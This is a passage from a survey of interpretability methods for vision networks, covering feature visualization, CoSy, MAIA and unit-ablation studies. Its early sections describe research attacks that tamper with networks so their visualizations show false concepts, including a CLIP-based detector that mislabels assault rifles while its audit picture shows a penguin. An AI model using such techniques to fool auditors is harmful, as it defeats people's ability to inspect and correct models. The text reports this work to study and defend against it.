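| Photograph of a feather | 2 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Photograph of a donut | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
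| Image during the search | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

$A$ equals $F$ on photographs and $D$ during the search, so the search takes the same steps as it would for the donut unit and produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every output unit of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. The visualization for each class then showed a different class. They also replaced $D$ with a unit whose weights contained the Mona Lisa, and the visualization showed the painting. The circuit's classifier was right on 99.49% of test images, and its mistakes lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.1% to 68.7%.

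Their second method needs no classifier. Borowski and colleagues had found that feature visualizations activate units far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50 and set its threshold so high that no photograph reaches it. The term stays at zero on photographs but dominates once the visualization search pushes the activation past the natural range. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

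A researcher could avoid the second trick by stopping the search before it leaves the natural range, but the image might then be unrecognizable, as happened when Borowski and colleagues tried this. Geirhos and colleagues expect a cycle of defenses and revised attacks, as has happened with images designed to make classifiers fail.

### Attacks that leave the design unchanged

Anyone who inspects the network's design can find these additions. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) got a similar result by training an existing network further, without adding any parts.

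Feature visualization starts from noise and repeatedly changes the image to increase a unit's activation. The attack trains the network further, changing the unit's activations on images between the noise and a chosen target image so that the gradient always points toward the target. A second training goal penalizes any change in the layer's activations on photographs. The attack works because photographs occupy a different part of image space from the images that the search passes through.

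Bareeva and colleagues altered a ResNet-50 so that the visualization of its "wolf spider" output showed the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian and the green of its tennis ball. The network's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly (AUC 1.00 after rounding). Small networks were harder to alter without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Among networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 percentage points and the widest between two and five.

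They also describe how someone could use the attack to deceive an auditor. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP, deliberately labeling every assault rifle as harmless. In the original model, the visualization of the assault-rifle direction shows the weapon, so an auditor who traced "harmless" verdicts back to that direction could discover the fault. After the attack, the visualization shows a penguin, but the detector still classifies every assault rifle as harmless.

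As a defense, they propose also looking at the unit's top images. For the rifle direction, the top 100 images before and after the attack had a Jaccard similarity (the same calculation as IoU) of 0.84, or about 91 images in common. For the spider unit, the figure was 0.56, or about 72 images. None of the rifle direction's top 100 images showed the penguin species from the false picture. For the spider unit, however, a Dalmatian had moved into first place, so an auditor who looked at only the top image would have seen the false picture confirmed.

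*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) weakens this defense further with an attack that changes top images and synthesized images together. The attack trains a network to respond strongly to anything close to two chosen photographs. In AlexNet, most channels of the attacked layer then had the same top images and the same synthesized image, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

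This attack can hide what a unit does or change it, depending on the layer. In conv5, the ranking of images by activation stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 between the original and altered channels, and the attack mainly replaced the images at the very top. In conv4, the correlation was −0.28, so those channels no longer respond to photographs as they did, and their new pictures may accurately show what they now respond to. Bareeva and colleagues raise the same concern, because the attack preserves the network's final answers but doesn't explicitly preserve its internal activations.

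Nanfack and colleagues also found a way to expose their attack. When they kept only the roughly 30% of connections that matter most to one conv5 channel and ran the search again, the channel's original picture returned. They then designed another attack that also disrupts this kind of analysis, but it became less effective when they tried to alter several channels' connections at once without losing accuracy.

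### What a label-overlap score would catch

Network Dissection scores a unit using only its activations on photographs, so a change that appears only during a visualization search can't affect the score. If no Broden image pushes the silent term in the ResNet-50 above zero, every activation map stays the same, and so does every IoU. The units would keep their original labels even though their visualizations all looked alike.

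A mismatch between a unit's visualization and its score is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of tampering. Gale and colleagues found many similar mismatches in an unaltered AlexNet, and Broden may lack the right label. To find the cause, a researcher could collect photographs of what the visualization shows and check whether they activate the unit.

If the picture and the score agree, the unit may still behave differently on inputs that the probing dataset lacks. Suppose that someone retrains the classifier $E$ in the feather circuit to output 0 whenever a photograph contains a certain sticker. Unit $A$ would then respond to donuts in any photograph with the sticker. If Broden contains no such photograph, the unit's score would be exactly that of an honest feather unit. (Someone could also tamper with the probing dataset itself.)

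Geirhos and colleagues tested their altered networks on photographs unlike the training images, using NINCO, a collection with none of ImageNet's classes. The network with the classifier gave the same answer as the original for 98.6% of images, and the network with silent terms did so for all of them. These results support the claim that the two alterations barely change behavior on photographs, but they can't rule out a hidden response to something absent from both ImageNet and NINCO.

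Someone who alters a network can decide where a search for an image ends, even though searching was supposed to help with this problem by reaching inputs that no collection contains. A score on photographs is harder to manipulate without changing what the unit does on those photographs, though an attack like Nanfack and colleagues' could change the score by changing the unit's strongest activations on natural images.

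### Does this matter for ordinary networks?

One objection is that these results reveal little about networks that nobody has tampered with, since nothing in ordinary training favors a switch that detects feature visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues accept that most developers mean well, and they present the altered networks mainly as proof that a unit can process photographs and synthesized images in separate ways. They then tested whether an unaltered Inception-V1 does something similar.

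They used the network's output units because each has a known class. If the visualization for "cat" represents what the network uses to recognize cats, it should produce activations in the earlier layers similar to those produced by cat photographs. For each layer, they ranked all the activations for each of two images and calculated how well the rankings agreed (Spearman correlation). They made three comparisons. Photographs of the same class gave the highest similarity that one could expect, $s_{\text{same}}$, and photographs of different classes gave a baseline, $s_{\text{diff}}$. Comparing visualizations with photographs of their own class gave $s_{\text{vis}}$. The result for each layer is

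$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

Comparing all the images in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues drew ten classes at random, with ten visualizations each. The similarity score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but they argue that the two should at least agree in the layers that respond to parts of objects.

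The comparison is proposed as a sanity check for new visualization methods. Failing it counts against a method, but passing doesn't show that the method is reliable. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit detects only the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but would lead viewers to think the unit detects cows.

Photographs from NINCO also differ from ImageNet, but those of the same class were much more similar to one another than visualizations were to photographs, except in the last few layers. Using images from outside the training collection therefore doesn't fully explain the low similarity between visualizations and photographs.

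A weakness of the experiment, though, is that it compares all the activations in a layer, including those unrelated to the class. A visualization that isolates feathers should differ from photographs of birds in every unit that responds to branches or sky, and supporters of feature visualization would count that difference as a success. Photographs of the same class also often share a background, which raises $s_{\text{same}}$ without making their central objects more alike. A fairer comparison would give more weight to the units that contribute most to the class's output.

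Even so, the problem doesn't seem limited to tampered networks. In at least one ordinary network, the standard method produces images that the network processes very differently from photographs. This doesn't prove that the images are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images", because people using these visualizations predicted the responses of GoogLeNet's channels well above chance. The evidence better supports their practical advice to use visualizations to explore a network and other methods to confirm what the visualizations suggest.

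### Visualizations closer to photographs

More recent work has found similar problems in other unaltered networks. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) made visualizations for ImageNet classes and classified each one with both the network that had produced it and CLIP.

| Network | Standard method, classified correctly by the same network | VITAL, same network | Standard method, classified correctly by CLIP | VITAL, CLIP |
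|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 100.0% | 2.8% | 63.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5% | 99.9% | 4.9% | 58.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 99.8% | 1.7% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 89.6% | 10.3% | 56.0% |

The standard search maximized the output for one class, but in four of the five networks another class usually had a higher output. Raising one output does not keep the other 999 low, so the image can activate the unit strongly without being a good example of its class.

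VITAL adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of real reference images, rather than searching for the highest activation. The references are photographs of the class when the target is a class, and the image patches that most activate the unit when the target is a unit inside the network. For units, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit.

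The result is more recognizable but depends on the choice of references. If a unit's top patches show only one of the things it responds to, VITAL cannot reveal the others. An attack that changes the top images would also change VITAL's picture. In a study, 58 participants described VITAL's class images more accurately than those of other methods, but Görgün and colleagues did not ask them to predict activations.

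*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph instead of noise. It raises the unit's activation while penalizing changes in the activations of an earlier layer. The paper repeats Geirhos and colleagues' comparison and finds that the resulting images follow paths similar to those of natural images. On average, the images were even more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. Without the penalty, the images drifted back toward ordinary visualizations.

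The method was likely to pass, because it starts from a photograph and penalizes the kind of changes that the comparison measures. But the result shows that not every synthesized image takes an unnatural path, so the problem lies in how the standard method searches. The method can also mislead people in its own way. When an iguana photograph was altered to activate the "school bus" output more strongly, it came to look more like a bus. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend showing changes only in regions that already contributed to the unit's activation.

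### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues prove that even a perfect search for the inputs that activate a unit most and least can't guarantee correct predictions of its activation on a new input. They assume that the viewer receives those inputs along with the unit's highest and lowest activation values.

A simple example has one input, $x$, between 0 and 1. It could be the brightness of a single pixel. Consider two units:

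$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x).$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so the viewer can receive identical information about them. At $x = 0.5$, however, the first is completely inactive and the second is fully active. Any estimate there must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two. (Each function also reaches one of its extremes at other inputs, but tilting the flat parts slightly would remove these ties and leave nearly the same gap.)

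The viewer could guarantee an error of at most 0.5 without looking at the inputs, by always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation. The theorem shows that no better guarantee is possible for neural networks in general. For any rule the viewer uses and any unit whose activation varies, another possible unit has the same extremes but an activation that the rule gets wrong by at least half the range. The viewer can't even reliably tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

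More knowledge about the unit helps only if it is very restrictive:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the extremes guarantee a good estimate? | Can they show which extreme a new value is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from a trained neural network | No | No |
| It never falls as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
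| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

In the example, if we knew that the activation changes by at most 1 per unit of $x$, the only possible function would be the straight line $f(x) = x$. If the limit were 2, both $f_1$ and $f_2$ would be possible again. Units in real networks have thousands of inputs and many bends, so none of the helpful conditions comes close to describing them.

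The theorem concerns a rule's worst-case error, the largest over all possible inputs, so a rule can fail even if it works for nearly every photograph. It also doesn't establish how often training produces pairs of units like $f_1$ and $f_2$. It therefore doesn't contradict the prediction experiments. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how likely training is to produce them.

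They also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps. People had tended to be worse at predicting a unit's responses when its search turned more sharply, with a correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship. They call the evidence preliminary.

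The argument also applies to top images, because knowing where a unit's five or ten highest values occur doesn't determine its values elsewhere. In the example, a single measurement at $x = 0.5$ would distinguish the two units. Tests on labeled photographs provide many such measurements across a unit's range, but they don't determine its response to other images.

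## Tests with images made for one unit

Photographs don't contain every combination of things that a test needs. Suppose that a unit responds to boats on water and hardly at all to open water, so a researcher concludes that it detects boats. Photographs of boats on dry land are rare, and without them the researcher can't tell whether the unit would respond to a boat anywhere. An experimenter can make the missing images, changing one property and keeping everything else the same. With invented activations, the result might be:

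| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 40 | 6 |
| No boat | 4 | 3 |

This unit responds only when both the boat and the water are present. It may detect the waterline along a hull, so "boat" is the wrong reading even though it fits nearly every photograph in the collection. Klotz and colleagues use the same idea in their edited bird photographs, which differ in one attribute.

### Ten units that respond to curves

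Curves suit this kind of test because a computer can draw them with any orientation and radius. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten curve units in layer 3b of GoogLeNet, though they had expected to need a week. The network had been trained to classify photographs, with no direct reward for detecting curves.

They divide the reading into four claims:

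1. *Causality*: the units respond to curves, and not to something that often accompanies curves.
2. *Generality*: they respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the color, texture or radius.
3. *Purity*: they have no meaningful second function.
4. *Family*: together, they cover all orientations.

Every feature visualization of these units showed a curve, even when the search had to produce images that differed from one another. If a unit responded about equally to curves and faces, its visualizations would probably have included some faces, so this test could have refuted the purity claim. Cammarata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't cover weaker responses. They also treat the visualizations as evidence of causality. That evidence looks weaker now than in 2020, because Geirhos and colleagues have built units whose visualizations show things that don't activate them in photographs.

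### What weak activations contained

To cover the rest of the range, the researchers examined one unit, number 379, in detail. They recorded its value before the network sets negative values to zero. This value averaged about −200 and was positive in only 11% of cases. They then drew random images from each part of the range.

| Total | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Highest | Curves like the one in the feature visualization |
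| Slightly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, some curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| Most negative | Curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

Cammarata then took a fixed number of images from each part of the unit's activation range, over 800 in total, and sorted them by hand without knowing their activations. He used four groups: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and curve facing another way. The groups corresponded closely to different levels of activation. The labels could have contradicted the interpretation of the unit, for instance if another kind of object had filled the middle of the range. However, Cammarata was the only labeler, and he knew what the unit was supposed to detect.

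Many images that he had labeled "unrelated" also activated the unit. To find out why, the researchers used the fact that the unit's total is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer,

$$\sum_j w_j a_j + b,$$

so each product $w_j a_j$ is one earlier unit's contribution. They synthesized a picture that excites the earlier units in proportion to these contributions. The pictures often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had also begun to see afterimages after looking at so many curves.

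Many of the images that activate unit 379 most show clocks, so it might detect clocks rather than curves, but the same pictures trace the activity to the curve of the rim. They are weak evidence that the "unrelated" images contain curves. Unit 379 gets input from curve units in the previous layer, so a picture built from the unit's inputs will probably contain pieces of curves whatever the image shows. A fairer check would be to ask raters who haven't seen these pictures to look for curves in the same images.

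Recall is harder to measure. Strong activations are so rare that, when images are weighted by how often each activation level occurs, most of those labeled as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labeling errors, so they don't report precision and recall. In an invented example, 500 of 100,000 images show clear curves and strongly activate the unit, while 89,000 leave it inactive. If the labeler wrongly marks 1% of the inactive images as curves, those 890 errors limit measured recall to 36%, even if the unit never misses a real curve.

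As an alternative, they multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs to get that level's share of the unit's average activation. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of that average. They attribute the other 45% to labeling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. This may be right, but that is a large share, and it makes the purity claim less secure than the others.

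### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Neuroscientists often describe a cell with a tuning curve, a graph of its response as one property of the stimulus changes. For the ten curve units, that property was orientation. As natural images of curves were rotated, each unit's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped responding, another began. Rotating an image doesn't change its objects, colors or textures, so those can't explain the pattern. However, the ten units leave two large gaps in the range of orientations, which other units that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill.

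The researchers also used drawings to vary curvature. Simple drawn curves raised unit 379's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and the curves that activated it most resembled its feature visualization. Changes in color and brightness made little difference, which supports the view that the unit detects curves in general. However, the unit also responded somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, so it may instead respond to any shape with the right orientation.

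The researchers used angles to test the rival reading, that the unit responds only to orientation. An angle activated the unit when one of its two lines matched the direction of the preferred curve, and activated it most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. They then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became a curve, and the highest activation increased at every step. If only orientation mattered, rounding the corner should have made little difference. A collection of photographs is unlikely to contain such a series, in which only roundness changes.

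The drawings also revealed behavior that the label "curve detector" doesn't describe. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The units also respond to short lines that stick out from the curve at right angles. Cammarata and colleagues offer several possible explanations for this but don't favor any of them.

Drawings have the opposite weakness to photographs, because they test only what the experimenter thought to draw. Unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, looked like a detector of upward curves that also responded at two other angles. Photographs gave a simpler explanation by showing that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers think of it as a detector of tilted circles.

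Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, later worked out from the weights how the network builds its curve units, and rebuilt the procedure as a network that people can understand. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet's early layers, focusing on the curve detectors, and found that at least some units that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to interpretable features. Finding ten units with a clear function therefore doesn't establish that single units are the natural parts of their layer.

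### One person at a microphone

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, also labeled images from across the activation range, but for much more abstract concepts. They studied CLIP and found units that respond to a subject whether it is photographed, drawn or written as a name. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they sorted about 650 images into categories. More than 90% of the images with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him. Images of people close to him, such as Mike Pence, activated the unit less strongly.

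They then searched for photographs of eleven people "giving a speech at a microphone", which kept the setting roughly constant while the person changed. A unit that responds to politicians giving speeches would have been active for most of the eleven. This unit was most active for Trump, and for the others its activation roughly followed how closely people associate them with him. They also noticed that some units respond to clearly different things at medium and strong activations, which counts against Zimmermann and colleagues' expectation that a unit behaves similarly over its whole range of activation.

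### CoSy: pictures of a description

An experimenter can draw a curve with a short program but needs an image generator to make pictures of a "swimming hole". *CoSy*, by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, uses one to compare methods that describe units in words. It generates 50 images from a unit's description and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on control photographs, usually validation images from ImageNet or Places365.

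One score is INVERT's AUC, calculated here on pairs of a generated image and a control photograph. The other is the mean activation difference,

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{generated}} - \bar{a}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}},$$

where $s_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs. If the description has nothing to do with the unit, AUC should be about 0.5 and MAD about 0.

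Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on output units, whose classes they knew. In four ImageNet classifiers, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen names. The generated images activated these units slightly more than real photographs of the same class did.

They then scored three methods on 50 random units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Each cell gives the average AUC, then the average MAD.

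| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

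MILAN is clearly last. INVERT usually has the highest AUC, the quantity it maximizes, while CLIP-Dissect has the highest MAD in five of the six networks. In the four convolutional networks, the AUCs of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect differ by at most 0.03, too little to prefer either method. The differences are larger in the two vision transformers (ViT), but INVERT is higher in one and CLIP-Dissect in the other.

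MILAN did better when Hernandez and colleagues compared its descriptions with those of people who had seen the same top images. Its low scores here may be partly due to the image generator, since MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into pictures.

In a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower for early layers. When a unit responded to simple patterns, the methods tended to name it after something complex. A fourth method, FALCON, had an AUC of about 0.5 there, though Kopf and colleagues had switched off its filter, which normally rejects most units. FALCON also scored lower than INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on the 27 units that pass the filter.

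### Narrow descriptions and typical pictures

A description can do well in CoSy even if it covers only a small part of what a unit detects. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and 12% of the control photographs show dogs. Generated pictures of Dalmatians would activate the unit more than all the photographs without dogs and half of those with dogs, so the AUC would be $0.88 + 0.12/2 = 0.94$. Pictures of assorted dogs would get the same score, although "Dalmatian" is much too narrow. If the unit also responds to something unrelated, that is even harder to detect. An unrelated thing that appears in 1% of the control photographs lowers the AUC by only about 0.005. Measures that depend mainly on recall generally have this weakness.

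Generated images share regularities that come from the generator. Kopf and colleagues measured image similarity in CLIP's representation and found that, with the prompt they used for ImageNet, generated images of the same class had an average similarity of 0.89 to one another but 0.72 to real photographs of that class. A unit could therefore respond to the way the generator usually draws a thing, such as its lighting, and the test would count that response as support for the description.

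Limited variety in the generated images may affect broad descriptions most. For "ladybug" and "pug", the researchers also generated images of every broader category that contains them, up to "entity". The images for broad terms were no more varied than those for narrow ones, so the score for "animal" may depend on a few typical animals rather than the full range the word covers.

These problems can also affect later methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that CoSy generates its test images much as their own method, LINE, generates the images that guide its search. If LINE selects a description because of biases in image generators, CoSy may give that description a high score for the same reason.

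### MAIA: a program that plans its own experiments

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, automated the cycle of proposing what a unit detects, testing the proposal and revising it. Their system, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a model that processes text and images, to write short programs. These can fetch the 15 images that activate the unit most, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation on any of them. MAIA often starts with the top images, forms a hypothesis and then makes images to test it. For example, when a unit seemed to respond to bow ties on pets, MAIA also tried a bow tie on a child. To limit confirmation bias, a separate copy of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier results can describe the images.

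Nobody knows the correct description of a unit inside a real network, so the researchers built 85 artificial units. Each one uses a program that searches an image for something named in text, and the unit's activation is the program's confidence that the thing is present. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

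People on Mechanical Turk saw a unit's true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and human experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%. The experts had the same tools as MAIA but described only a quarter of the units. When MAIA was compared with the experts, people preferred MAIA's description 53% of the time. These figures don't show how often a description was correct, because the better of two descriptions can still be wrong. The artificial units are limited to simple concepts that the program finds reliably, and real units are probably messier.

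The researchers used generated images to test descriptions of units in three real networks. Each unit had three descriptions, from MAIA, MILAN and an expert. For each description, GPT-4 wrote 14 prompts, half for images that should activate the unit and half for images that shouldn't. Another copy of GPT-4 then matched each description with the seven prompts, out of all 42, that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. This can expose some descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to trains and instruments, but one description mentions only trains. A violin from another description's prompts may be among the seven worst fits for "trains", and the unit's high activation on that image would count against the description. The test can catch this omission only if one of the other descriptions includes instruments. By this test, MAIA predicted activations better than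 MILAN in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also gave MAIA a task that resembles the boat problem. A ResNet-18 network had learned to recognize four dog breeds from generated pictures in which each breed usually had the same kind of background. MAIA tested 50 of the network's units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on those 22 units alone and tested it on pictures with different pairings of breed and background.

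| Units used | Accuracy on the new pairings |
|---|---|
| All 512, original network | 73.1% |
| 22 chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 23 chosen with MILAN | 78.6% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The accuracy would probably have been lower if MAIA had often mislabeled background units as breed units. This test is more demanding than a vote between two descriptions, but it covers only one network.

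MAIA's main weakness is its tools. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and the generator had trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag. These errors can reverse a conclusion. If the editor fails to remove a bow tie, the unit stays active and the bow tie seems not to matter. The researchers therefore told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of the bow tie. MAIA's descriptions became more accurate with a better image generator, and less accurate when it worked without the top images or without the generated ones. The researchers warn that people still need to check for confirmation bias and for conclusions based on too few images.

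More recent systems keep the same basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets the agent reuse the results of earlier experiments in its code, and replaces GPT-4V with newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to name sparse autoencoder features, with shorter instructions for small models that run on a researcher's own computers. The agent may stop as soon as it is confident, and must answer after 25 rounds. The instructions favor experiments with only one to three prompts or edits at a time, so the agent may still draw conclusions from too few images.

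## Removing and forcing units to test what they do

Images made for one unit can show what excites it, but not whether the network uses the response. A high IoU can't show this either, because it depends only on the unit's activation, $a_k(x)$, and not on $g$, the part of the network after the unit.

To test use, a researcher overwrites the unit's activation, leaves the other units alone and compares the outputs before and after. Ablation, or removal, puts a constant in place of the activation, either zero or the unit's average $\bar{a}_k$ over many images. Forcing puts in a high value $h$ instead:

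$$g\big(0,\, a_{\neg k}(x)\big), \qquad g\big(\bar{a}_k,\, a_{\neg k}(x)\big), \qquad g\big(h,\, a_{\neg k}(x)\big).$$

For a convolutional channel, the researcher can overwrite the whole activation map or only some positions in it.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They scored each unit with the selectivity index that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS. Then they set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose.

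If selective units were more important to a network, selectivity would correlate positively with the damage caused by removing a unit. The correlation was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less. In the ResNet-50, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers got similar results with mutual information, which also measures information a unit carries about several classes.

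Other experiments in the paper suggest that networks that depend heavily on single units generalize worse. Networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks that had learned the true labels. Batch normalization made networks more robust to removal and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or synthesizing images for them, may mislead researchers. They also point out that they measured selectivity only for classes, so the result may not apply to units that detect other features, such as wheels.

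### What the average hides

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test and also measured accuracy for each class. The images that most activate one conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on Places365 show beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

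An invented network with 100 equally common classes shows how a selective unit can look unimportant:

| Unit removed | Change for one class | Change for each of the other 99 | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective unit | −30 points | +0.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Unselective unit | −0.5 points | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |

Removing the unselective unit lowers overall accuracy more than twice as much as removing the selective one, but it doesn't severely reduce accuracy on any single class. The slight gains in the first row can occur because the network no longer mistakes some images from other classes for the damaged class. Zhou and colleagues also found small gains of this kind.

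Removing a single unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points for more than half of the conv5 units. Chance inflates this figure somewhat, because it uses each unit's worst loss across 365 classes, each with 200 test images. As a control, the researchers rotated the layer at random, set one rotated coordinate at a time to zero and rotated the activations back. The worst-class losses were smaller than for the original units, which is evidence that the units are more natural parts of the network than random mixtures are. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

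Results from the same AlexNet support both sides of the disagreement. Removing less selective units caused larger overall losses, in line with Morcos and colleagues, but removing more selective units caused larger losses on the class each unit affected most. A unit's best IoU with a Broden concept also predicted this worst-class loss, though less well than class selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units matching a concept contribute to many classes, as a bed unit does.

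Averaging across classes explains less of what Morcos and colleagues found in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks. With only ten classes, a loss of 30 points on one class lowers the average by three points, a noticeable drop. Batch normalization may explain part of the difference, because Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Zhou and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet made the worst-class losses smaller.

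### Twenty units for a ski resort

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues removed units to find which ones matter most for each scene class. They set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network to zero, one at a time and without retraining. After each removal, they measured how well the network could tell, for example, ski resorts from all other scenes. The test was balanced, so guessing would score 50%. They ranked the units using training photographs, then used photographs held back from training to measure the effect of removing whole groups of units.

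The four most important units for ski resorts had the dissection labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the four most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6 points.

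The first result is the stronger evidence because the damage was severe for one class and slight for the rest. The claim that 20 units are nearly enough depends on the balanced test. Ski resorts are only one of 365 classes, so on the full collection the reduced network's false alarms could far outnumber its hits, as with the airplane unit.

Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes tended to have a higher IoU with their dissection labels, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret. A high overlap score is therefore some evidence that the network uses a unit, at least in this layer. It doesn't guarantee that a particular unit matters, because the relationship is only a tendency.

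Bau and colleagues found further support in adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original class and the false one.

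### Trees and doors in generated pictures

Removing a unit from a classifier changes only its class scores. A network that produces pictures allows a more direct test, because the object itself can appear or disappear. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied the generator, the part of a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of, say, a church or a kitchen. Its units act before the picture exists, so a "tree" unit may help to draw trees but doesn't detect them.

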